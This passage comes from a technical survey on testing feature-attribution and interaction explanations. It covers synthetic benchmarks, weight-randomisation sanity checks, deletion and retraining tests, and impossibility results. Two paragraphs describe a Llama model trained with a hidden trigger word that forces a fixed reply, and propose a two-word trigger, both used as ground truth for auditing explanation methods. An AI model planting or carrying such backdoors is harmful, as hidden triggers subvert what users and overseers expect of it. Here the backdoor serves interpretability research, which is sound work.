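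*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, by Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), defines the true importance of a part of the input as the change in the trained model's output when that part is removed. For images, they used silhouettes of artificial birds and removed a wing or a beak. They adapted an earlier benchmark whose training data included birds with missing parts, so that removing a part didn't create inputs unfamiliar to the model. They also turned the outlines into time series and added a table with three features.

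One study compared nine explanation methods by how far each explanation overlapped with the measured importance, where 1 is a perfect score. On silhouettes, all six methods tested scored between 0.29 and 0.38. On time series, RISE, which averages the output over random masks, scored highest at 0.52, while KernelSHAP scored 0.007. On the tabular data, the plain gradient scored 0.98 and the other five methods scored between 0.56 and 0.78.

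The gradient's success is weak evidence that it is a good method in general. For the table, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined removal as lowering a feature by one of 100 small steps. The true score is then nearly the slope of the output, which is what a gradient measures. Integrated gradients scored 0.64 partly because it measures how the output changes all the way from zero, not over one small step. The test on birds has a further problem. It removes one part at a time, so if either of two parts is enough for the prediction, both get a true score of zero, and an explanation that correctly reported this redundancy would score lower.

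### Finding a pair and saying how it acts

Oh's benchmark tests whether methods can find interactions among eight features, using formulas such as $x_1+x_2+5x_3x_4$. It tests each method both on the formula itself and on models trained on noisy data from it, which separates the method's errors from the model's. Oh scored each method by precision, the share of its top $k$ pairs that interact in the formula, where $k$ is the number of interacting pairs the formula contains.

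| Model explained | $n$-Shapley values | TreeSHAP interactions | Oh's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula itself | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| XGBoost | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | – | 0.86 |

TreeSHAP computes Shapley interactions exactly for models made of decision trees. All the methods did well. They scored lower on the trained models than on the formula, partly because the models had learned small interactions that the formula doesn't contain. Friedman's H-statistic, an older measure that describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, was perfect on the random forest but reached only 0.15 on the neural network. In the one test with correlated features, interventional removal found the true pair more reliably than conditional removal, the opposite of the result for brackets.

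Finding the pair doesn't reveal how its members affect each other. Oh's example uses two features spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a rule that checks whether each is above 0.5. Suppose the model returns 1 if either feature is high, and both are. The output is 1 with both features kept, 1 with either one kept, and 0.75 on average with neither, so the interaction is $1-1-1+0.75=-0.25$. Now suppose the model returns 1 only if both are high, and only $x_1$ is. The interaction is $0-0.5-0+0.25=-0.25$ again. A reader given only this value could not tell whether $x_1$ is redundant because $x_2$ is enough without it, as in the first model, or blocked because $x_2$ is too low, as in the second.

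For each feature, Oh's method measures the effect of adding the feature to a random input, the effect of removing it from the real input, and the combined effect of all the other features. The difference between the first two effects is the interaction. The method then uses a set of rules to label the feature as inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated (blocked by another feature) or reversed. On trained models, the labels matched the known mechanism in 86% to 88% of cases overall, and in about 75% of cases for redundant and gated features. Labels based only on a feature's own Shapley score and its pair score were right about half the time and never identified a redundant or gated feature.

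When Oh also used the sign of the partner's own score, accuracy rose to between 91% and 94%, so the Shapley scores already contained the missing information. In the example, $x_2$ alone raises the output of the first model by 0.25 and lowers that of the second by 0.25. An analyst who already has interaction scores can therefore recover much of the mechanism by reading a pair's score alongside both single scores. Oh also reports that the method's labels on trained models matched its own labels on the formulas in 95% of cases, which measures consistency more than correctness. That figure depends on the smallest effect that the user chooses to count, and falls to between 60% and 70% when this threshold is very low.

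### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) ask whether an explanation contains enough information to reproduce the model's predictions. They turn the explanation into one curve per feature, read off each feature's effect for a new input, add these up and compare the total with the model's output. They fit only an overall level, so a good score can't come from a powerful second model.

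SHAP averaged an $R^2$ of 0.80 across 13 real datasets and four kinds of model. Accumulated local effects, which add up small changes within narrow ranges of a feature, averaged 0.71, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of a model. SHAP scored lower than partial dependence on all five of their artificial datasets with independent features, by an average of 0.005. SHAP's lead on real data therefore depends on correlated features.

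A method can't score higher on this test by finding interactions. If a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero, both partial dependence curves are flat and $R^2$ is zero, however accurately the curves were computed. Adding curves for pairs of features would fix this, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features, and choosing which to keep would reintroduce the fitting that Selbæk and Hammer wanted to avoid.

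Their most useful experiment evaluates common measures of explanation quality. They damaged explanations by known amounts, adding noise to the curves or shuffling each curve's values, and checked whether the measures scored the intact version higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Measure | Prefers intact to noisy (largest noise) | Prefers intact to shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.99 | 1.00 |
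| Selbæk and Hammer's $R^2$ | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Infidelity | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Sparseness | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Infidelity, which compares predicted with actual changes in output under small perturbations, usually gave the shuffled explanation a better score than the real one. Sparseness and complexity give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, and noise often makes an explanation more concentrated. Half of the measures failed in this test, which matters because researchers use measures like these when no right answer is available.

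### From small models to large ones

In these experiments, the Shapley interaction indices were the most reliable way to find interacting pairs, as long as removed features were replaced with realistic values. With replacements drawn together from the data, they scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on brackets and palindromes, and the related $n$-Shapley values did about as well on Oh's trained models. With zeros as replacements, the same indices scored close to chance on both languages. Integrated Hessians and Archipelago got everything right on the easiest language only with a particular baseline for each. Whether conditional or interventional replacement is better remains unsettled, since one worked better on brackets and the other on Oh's correlated features.

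These successes come from inputs small enough for the scores to be calculated exactly. Jumelet and Zuidema limited their English sentences to 14 tokens for that reason, and Oh's main comparison used eight features. On longer inputs an analyst has to estimate the scores, and KernelSHAP's results show that even a sound index can give wrong scores when it is estimated poorly. None of these benchmarks tests a hierarchical explanation.

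Of the models in these tests, the closest to a modern chatbot is a one-billion-parameter Llama model that Lee and colleagues trained to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appears. A correct explanation should put all the weight on that word. In a version trained to respond very reliably, deleting one word at a time put all the weight on the trigger, Shapley value sampling put 67% there, and integrated gradients put 4%. In a version that kept more of its ordinary abilities, the methods ranked in the same order, but the best of them put only 8% on the trigger.

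To test interactions, someone could instead train the model to give the reply only when two particular words both appear, and then check whether that pair gets the largest score. This would test the removal rule, the index and the estimator together, on the kind of model the analyst wants to explain. A planted rule may still be easier to find than the interactions a model learns from ordinary text, and the fall from 100% to 8% suggests that results can depend heavily on how the rule was trained in.

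## Testing an explanation where the right answer is unknown

Nobody knows the correct scores for a network that a bank or hospital already uses, so an analyst can't mark an explanation right or wrong. The analyst can instead change something, such as the network's weights, the input or the training run, and see whether the scores behave as faithful scores would. These checks can expose a bad explanation, but an explanation that passes all of them may still be wrong.

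### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) worried in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that researchers judged explanations by how they looked. A saliency map colours the pixels of an image by their attribution scores. An edge detector, which traces outlines without a network, produced maps very similar to those of some popular methods.

The main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputes the saliency map for the same input. The cascading version randomises the layers one after another, from the output back towards the input, and compares the maps at every step. If a map stays the same throughout, it can't depend on anything the network learned. A second test trains a new network on shuffled labels. The network learns to reproduce more than 95% of them, which it can do only by memorising them, so its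 maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through each ReLU unit, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. The result for integrated gradients depended on the comparison. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization fell to zero almost immediately. The outline remains because integrated gradients multiplies its sensitivities by the difference between the input and the baseline, whatever the network computes. The method may therefore fail the test if the analyst ignores the signs of the scores but pass if the signs are kept.

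A pass may also mean only that a method is noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, a common measure of the similarity between two images. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance, so their similarity is close to zero, which the test counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an unearned advantage.

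A failure can be misleading too, because scrambling only the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, no upper layers can respond to it, whether trained or random, so a faithful method must score it near zero both before and after scrambling. Some architectures also have connections that carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of one such network, the network's scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores.

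They also found that the scrambling test can contradict other tests. Guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient methods when they scrambled the weights, but substantially better when they blurred the highest-ranked parts of each image and tracked the prediction. They conclude that scrambling is not a sound way to rank methods, and the noise problem alone justifies that conclusion. But their argument about intact lower layers doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's maps stayed similar when every layer was random.

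Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer an explanation for that result. A handwritten digit is the only object on its background, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it, and a correct map would then highlight it for both. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the picture. One task put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

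So guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, on at least some tasks. An analyst should run the test on the task at hand. If the map of a chest scan looks the same when the network has random weights, the map is not evidence about the trained network, even if the method works well on pairs of photographs.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised tests. One, the smooth version, averages each saliency map over about 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank modestly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

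The efficient version scrambles every layer at once and doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into a histogram and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. If $e$ is the original explanation and $\hat e$ the one from the random network, the result is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Hedström and colleagues expect a positive value from a faithful method, because a random network offers no clear evidence for the method to find. Pure noise gets about zero, since its entropy is the same before and after scrambling, so this version largely fixes the problem with SSIM. However, a histogram does not record position. If scrambling moved all the importance from one word to another, the explanation would change completely but the result would still be zero. A short sentence also has too few words to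 fill a histogram, so this version suits images better than text.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results can depend on how the random weights are drawn. An analyst should state how they were drawn and repeat the test with several random networks.

### Scrambling tests for interactions and trees

Researchers have rarely applied these tests to interaction scores. Janizek and colleagues applied them to Integrated Hessians, using a small network with five input features. They compared this network's interactions with those of a random network and those of a network trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlation was 0 in both cases, so Integrated Hessians clearly passed, but the network was far simpler than an image classifier or a language model.

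Indices computed from masked outputs, such as Faith-Shap, pass the scrambling test almost automatically, because they use only the network's outputs and will normally change when those outputs change. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives a theoretical bound that suggests this, and confirms it for single-feature scores on four networks, from a small model of wine quality to a deep image classifier. It also computes the original scores twice to show how much of the difference comes from sampling alone. For these indices, the test is mainly useful for catching software faults, such as code that reads saved outputs from the wrong network.

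A hierarchical explanation can fail more easily, because the tree may not depend on the network. ShapBPT, for example, builds its tree from the colours in the image, so a random network gets exactly the same tree and only the scores can differ. The method in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) repeatedly divides an image into quarters and keeps the pieces whose Shapley values are high enough. Its scrambling test used a small network trained on synthetic images. The example maps broke down completely once the weights were random, but so did the maps of every other method in the comparison, so the test didn't distinguish between the methods. It also didn't test the shape of the tree, because the division into quarters is the same for any network.

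No comparable test seems to exist for trees whose shape is meant to reflect the network, such as those of ACD and HEDGE. The closest is a study by Singh and colleagues that asked students to tell an accurate network from a copy with shuffled weights, but it measured how well people could use the explanations. A simple, direct test would be to build a tree for the trained network and for several random ones, then count how many groups each pair of trees shares. If the trained network's tree shares as many groups with the random trees as they share with one another, its shape comes from the sentence and the merging rule.

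### Deleting the top-ranked features

A deletion test removes features in order of importance and records the prediction after each removal. If the ranking is right, the prediction should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so the prediction should rise quickly. The area under each curve summarizes the test in a single number, which the analyst compares with the result for a random order. Without that comparison, a steep fall may only show that the network's predictions are sensitive to damaged inputs.

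These tests need a removal rule, and they are partly circular if they use the same rule as the explanation. For the earlier model $g(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10x_1(1-x_2)$, the input $(1,0)$ never occurs in the data. The negative interventional score of $x_2$ depends on this impossible input, and so does a deletion test that replaces $x_2$ with 0 at $(1,1)$. The replacement raises the output from 1 to 11, which seems to confirm the score, but a test with a different removal rule would give more independent evidence.

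Retraining is another way to avoid off-distribution inputs. In the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR), the analyst deletes the top-ranked features from every example and trains a new network on what is left. Because the new network learns from inputs with gaps, such inputs are no longer off-distribution. If the network's accuracy falls much further than after random deletions, the top-ranked features were useful. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests, but it requires a complete training run for each proportion of features deleted, which is infeasible for a large language model.

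ROAR also tests a different network from the one that needs explaining. Suppose that every negative review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and the original network uses only "dreadful". A correct explanation ranks "dreadful" first. But if that word is deleted from all the reviews, a new network trained on them learns to use "awful" with no loss of accuracy, so the test counts against the correct explanation. The new network can also learn the labels from where words are missing, for example if an explanation tends to pick words near the end of negative reviews and near the start of positive ones.

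For interactions there is a more basic difficulty, which Janizek and colleagues illustrate with the function

$$f=x_1+x_2+0.1\,x_3x_4$$

at an input where every feature is 1. The only interaction is between $x_3$ and $x_4$, but deleting that pair lowers the output by just 0.1, while deleting $x_1$ and $x_2$ lowers it by 2. A deletion test would therefore favour a method that wrongly ranked $x_1,x_2$ as the strongest interaction. Janizek and colleagues got around this by generating labels from known interactions, adding noise to one interaction at a time and retraining. That works only where the interactions are known in advance.

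On a real network, an analyst can compare removing the features separately with removing them together:

| Pair | Drop without the first | Drop without the second | Drop without both | Sum of separate drops minus joint drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1,x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_3,x_4$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column is the discrete derivative with all other features present. Computing it for a pair takes four runs of the network, including one on the intact input. The other runs remove at most two features, so their inputs stay close to the real one. A group of three takes eight runs. The derivative covers only one context, while most indices average over many. In the three-feature majority vote, the derivative is −1 for every pair, but the Shapley interaction index is 0. A mismatch is thus a reason to check other contexts before rejecting the score.

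### Changing a feature inside the network

Some explanations score a network's internal features instead of its inputs, and researchers can test these by changing the internal activity directly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this on the language model GPT-2 Small, using a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

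Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features. They then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. To measure a feature's real effect, they increased its activity, passed the result back into GPT-2, and recorded the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They measured this change against a run with the autoencoder in place but no feature altered, so that the autoencoder's own errors would not count as effects.

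Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects. The correlation for direction (whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful") was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These results are limited evidence about SHAP, because SHAP explained the probe while the effects came from GPT-2. SHAP values are exact for a linear probe, so the explanation of the probe can't have been wrong. The correlations may be weak because the probe relied on features that GPT-2 hardly uses when it predicts the next word.

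The result for direction also has a simpler cause. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences, which for a linear probe gives

$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar x_j-\mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average activity in those sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its average in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the two averages differ only by chance. The sign of the difference is close to a coin flip, and multiplying by it destroys the information in the sign of the weight. The weights alone had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects.

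SHAP scores for individual sentences avoid this cancellation, so they allow a fairer test. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared them with the effect of setting each feature to zero. Among the features active in a sentence, the average correlation for direction was still low, at 0.144 with the linear probe and 0.094 with a small neural-network probe.

They also edited sentences so that the source of the change was known. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP separated the changed features from the others with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, the score was 0.520, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction 77% of the time. An input may therefore be missing something important even if it gets low scores.

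A cleaner version of the experiment would apply SHAP to GPT-2's preference itself, so that the scores and the interventions concern the same quantity. It could also test interactions by changing two internal features separately and then together. The off-distribution objection would still apply, because artificially increasing one feature can create internal activity that never occurs in normal use.

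### Agreement between methods

In the same study, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well on the neural-network probe, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but all three matched the measured effects poorly. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right, especially when they share a baseline and explain the same probe.

Explanation methods also often disagree about the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) used interviews with data scientists to define disagreement, then found it often when comparing six methods on eight models and four real datasets.

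Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap do on the fraud detector. Sarpong and Commey therefore suggest several checks before treating a disagreement as real. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compares their removal rules and baselines, and finally reruns both with more computation to rule out estimation error.

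For interaction scores, the analyst should also compare the index and the order. If two programs use the same outputs, features, value function, index and order, their exact scores must be identical. Any difference that remains at a large budget indicates a software fault, so this comparison is a good way to test new code. If only the index differs, both sets of scores can be correct, and the analyst has to decide which definition fits the question.

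### Retraining and correlated features

Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models with different explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this is unavoidable when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. No ranking of such features can be faithful (match the importance scores of the model it describes), stable (stay the same after retraining) and complete (put every pair of features in order) at once. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

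The proof uses two correlated features, $j$ and $k$, and two good models, one of which relies more on $j$ and the other more on $k$. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other. A stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to whichever model relies more on the lower-ranked feature.

The theorem assumes that both kinds of model exist. They do when the features are interchangeable, and then either order is equally likely. If one of two correlated features is clearly the better predictor, most training runs may produce models that rely more on it, and the ranking may be stable in practice.

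Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them, which they regard as a lower bound. This figure, like most of their evidence, comes from gradient-boosted trees. The feature that the first tree happens to choose absorbs most of the shared signal. In their basic formula, it ends up looking more important than its partner by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

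where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is a factor of about 5.3, although they needed a correction that reduces it to match their experiments. For neural networks, they conclude that the imbalance depends on the random initial weights. The 68% therefore can't be carried over to deep networks, and an analyst has to measure the instability for the network in question.

An unstable ranking can still be correct about the model it explains. If a bank's current model relies on income and a retrained one would rely on the ratio of debt to income, an explanation that names income is faithful to the current model. It is misleading when someone reads it as a finding about borrowers, or about every model the bank might have trained.

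The argument also covers interactions, since the proof doesn't require $j$ and $k$ to be single features. If $x_2$ has a near-copy, a network from one training run may multiply $x_3$ by $x_2$, and a network from the next may multiply it by the copy. The top-ranked pair then differs between the two networks, even though both have learned the same relationship.

To find out which rankings are unstable, Caraker and colleagues train $M$ models, at least five, and calculate for each pair of features

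$$Z=\frac{\bar\Delta}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap between the two importance scores and $\hat\sigma$ is its standard deviation across models. They call a pair unstable if $Z$ is between −1.96 and 1.96. Suppose the average gap is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Five models give a $Z$ of about 0.9, and 25 models with the same average and spread give 2.0. A low $Z$ from five models may therefore mean only that five were too few.

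To remedy this, they average the importance scores over 25 or more models and report a tie where the features are interchangeable. In their experiments, this reduced reversals to below 1%. However, the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, while an applicant refused by one model needs an explanation of that model.

Stability under small changes to the input takes much less work to test. The analyst alters the input slightly, in ways that barely affect the prediction, and records the largest change in the explanation's scores, a measure called max-sensitivity. An explanation that never changes gets a perfect value of zero, so a low value counts in an explanation's favour only if the explanation has also passed the scrambling test.

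### Which checks to run, and what to report

It makes sense to start with the cheap checks, because an explanation that fails one of them may not be worth testing further:

1. Repeat the calculation with a new random seed and twice as many masks. If the top groups change, increase the number of masks before doing anything else.
2. Replace all the weights with random ones and recompute the scores. For a hierarchical explanation, compare the shape of the tree as well.
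3. Recompute the scores under a second removal rule, and keep only the groups that remain important under both.
4. Remove the members of each top group separately and together, and do the same for some random groups of the same size. The top groups should show clearly larger interactions.
5. If the conclusion concerns the data, or networks trained in this way, retrain at least five times and compare the rankings.
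6. If the conclusion concerns the network's internal steps, change the relevant internal features and measure the effect on the output being explained.

For ten top pairs and ten random ones, the fourth check takes at most 61 runs of the network, compared with tens of thousands for a SPEX search. Someone who can reach a chatbot only through a commercial service can't scramble its weights, retrain it or alter its internal features, so they can use only the first, third and fourth checks. These can support a claim about the chatbot's outputs but not about its internal steps.

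For reporting the results, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist. They designed it for single-feature scores, so the last column of this table adds what a reader would need for interactions and trees:

| Item | What to state | Addition for interactions and trees |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the exact output explained | – |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any changes made for display | Which features may form a group |
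| R3 | The baseline | – |
| R4 | The value function | The second removal rule, and what changed |
| R5 | How masks or paths were chosen | The rule for merging or splitting |
| R6 | Which axioms hold | The index and its order |
| R7 | The number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty | The fit to masked outputs not used in the search |
| R8 | The result of a randomisation test | Separate results for scores and tree shape |
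| R9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Joint against separate removal |
| R10 | Known failure modes that may apply | Larger interactions that the order leaves out |

For item R9, Sarpong and Commey accept infidelity as one measure of faithfulness, but it did badly in Selbæk and Hammer's experiments with shuffled explanations, so it shouldn't be the only measure. The suggested stability measures cover only small changes to the input, so they would not reveal a ranking that reverses when the model is retrained.

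Sarpong and Commey's own example of a completed checklist gives no stability result of any kind. It describes a boosted-tree credit-risk model, reports an infidelity of 0.012, and notes a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. Caraker and colleagues use the same two features to illustrate a ranking that can flip between training runs. A reader of the checklist would not know whether retraining the model would reverse the order of these two features.

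## What may be concluded from an explanation

Suppose that an explanation of a bank's model gives an applicant's income a positive score, and that the score has passed every available check. Even if the scores are exact, they don't imply that a higher income would raise the output, or that changing a feature with a score of zero would have no effect.

A model with a single feature is enough to show this. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

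$$f_A(x)=x,\qquad f_B(x)=\begin{cases}4x & \text{if } x\le\tfrac12\\[2pt] 3-2x & \text{if } x>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

The output of $f_A$ rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The output of $f_B$ rises from 0 to 2 at the midpoint, then falls to 1 at the input. The Shapley value and integrated gradients give the feature a score of 1 in both models because both outputs increase by 1 overall. But the slopes near the input are 1 and −2, so raising the feature to 1.1 raises the output of $f_A$ to 1.1 and lowers that of $f_B$ to 0.8.

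Two models can also get different scores even if they behave identically near the input. If a third model matches $f_A$ above the midpoint but outputs −1 at the baseline, its score is 2.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every attribution method with two common properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is measured here from the average output over the baseline. Linearity here concerns only models without interactions. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were explained alone.

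The difficulty the theorem identifies arises when someone uses the scores to infer how the model behaves near the input. The two properties are compatible, since SHAP with interventional removal has both, as does integrated gradients on suitably smooth models.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat that inference as a statistical test. A user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows as feature $j$ varies within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. For instance, the output might rise with the feature or fall. The user sees only the scores $\Phi(f)$ and rejects the first behaviour with probability $h(\Phi(f))$. If $\mathcal F_0$ contains all models with the first behaviour and $\mathcal F_1$ all models with the other one, the test has

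$$\text{specificity}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\bigl[1-h(\Phi(f))\bigr],\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\Phi(f))$$

These are the probabilities of a correct answer for the least favourable model of each kind. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the explanation and rejects with a fixed probability $\tau$ gets $1-\tau$ and $\tau$, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no test based on complete and linear scores can do better:

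$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

It needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range of interest. If the baseline is the training data, a single example with a sufficiently different value may be enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that show either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition for simple behaviours such as rising and falling.

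The proof is short. If a model depends on feature $j$ through a separate function $f_j$, linearity and completeness together fix the score:

$$\Phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

The score depends only on the model's output at the input and its average output over the baseline. Changing the slope of $f_j$ outside the range of interest can set that average, and so the score, to any number without altering the model's behaviour near the input. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have the same score, and no test based only on the score can tell them apart.

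### Interaction scores have the same limit

Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to changes in several features at once, but the explanation still has only one score per feature. The same bound holds when interaction scores are added, because the models in the proof contain no interactions. With a fixed baseline or interventional removal, every index described earlier gives a score of zero to all pairs and larger groups of features in these models, so the interaction scores add nothing to the single-feature scores.

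Interaction scores can even mislead about interactions. Multiply each of the two one-feature models by a second feature, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$:

| | $f_A(x_1)\,x_2$ | $f_B(x_1)\,x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output, nothing kept | 0 | 0 |
| Output, only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ kept | 0 | 0 |
| Output, both kept | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction score | 1 | 1 |
| Output if $x_1$ rises to 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
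| Output if $x_2$ rises to 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Output if both rise to 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
| Interaction between the two increases | +0.01 | −0.02 |

An index with a fixed baseline uses only the outputs at the four masked inputs, which are the corners of a square, and those outputs are the same for both models. Near the input, however, the features reinforce each other in one model and work against each other in the other. Integrated gradients distinguishes this pair because it follows the path between two corners. It gives the features scores of 0.5 and 0.5 in the first model, and −0.25 and 1.25 in the second. But it cannot distinguish $f_A$ from $f_B$ themselves.

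### Does the worst case happen in practice?

The theorem covers worst-case models, which training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a result about averages and with experiments.

The average result concerns very simple models that were not designed to deceive, such as $f(x)=ax^2-x$ at the input 1. The slope there is $2a-1$, but if the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of $\tfrac12$, the score is $\tfrac a2-1$. With $a=1$, the slope is 1 and the score is −0.5. The signs disagree whenever $a$ is between $\tfrac12$ and 2, which happens about 29% of the time if $a$ follows a standard normal distribution.

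For the experiments, they trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess positions, proteins and the age of abalone. The other three were image collections: handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked how well the original scores answered two questions:

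- Recourse: would increasing the feature raise the output more than decreasing it?
- Spurious features: is the output unusually sensitive to the feature?

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better. These three methods examine the model only near the input. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

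The results on tabular data are strong evidence against using SHAP for recourse, since the networks were trained in the ordinary way and the questions tested are ones applicants ask. The image results matter less because each test concerned a single pixel, and few people want to know what would happen if one pixel became slightly brighter. An explanation that is useless for that question could still correctly identify a large region that the network's output depends on.

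### Asking the model directly

The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. At the input, it correctly gives −2 for $f_B$. But nobody knows in advance how small the changes must be, and the gradient does not show that $f_B$ reverses direction at the midpoint.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend running the model on altered inputs. To find out whether a feature matters, an analyst draws $n$ random values from the range of interest and checks whether the output changes at any of them. If the slope never exceeds $L$ and the goal is to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$, their formula for the sensitivity is

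$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{n}$$

with no false alarms. For $L=1$, a 1% change in output and a range of 5%, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and for ten features they estimate roughly 20,000. The guarantee also requires a bound on the slope, which is hard to obtain for a deep network.

A specific question is much simpler to answer. If an applicant wants to know how an extra €5,000 of income would change the model's output, we can run the model again with the higher income.

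### Features that cannot change the prediction

The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no features, because they have no nearby values to vary, but their scores can still be misread. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. A Shapley value can also be near zero because positive and negative effects cancel.

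Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, study such errors using a definition of relevance from logic. A group of features guarantees the prediction if fixing their values keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. Such a group is minimal if no smaller group inside it also guarantees the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal group, and irrelevant otherwise.

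Their example is a classifier with three yes-or-no features:

$$\kappa(x)=\begin{cases}x_2 & \text{if } x_1=1\\ x_3 & \text{if } x_1=0\end{cases}$$

It can be read as an imaginary lending rule in which $x_1$ means employed, $x_2$ means sufficient income and $x_3$ means sufficient savings. The bank judges employed applicants on income and everyone else on savings, so it refuses an applicant who has a job and sufficient savings but too little income. The only minimal group for this refusal is employment and income, so savings are irrelevant. But if all eight inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are −1/4 for employment, −3/8 for income and +1/8 for savings.

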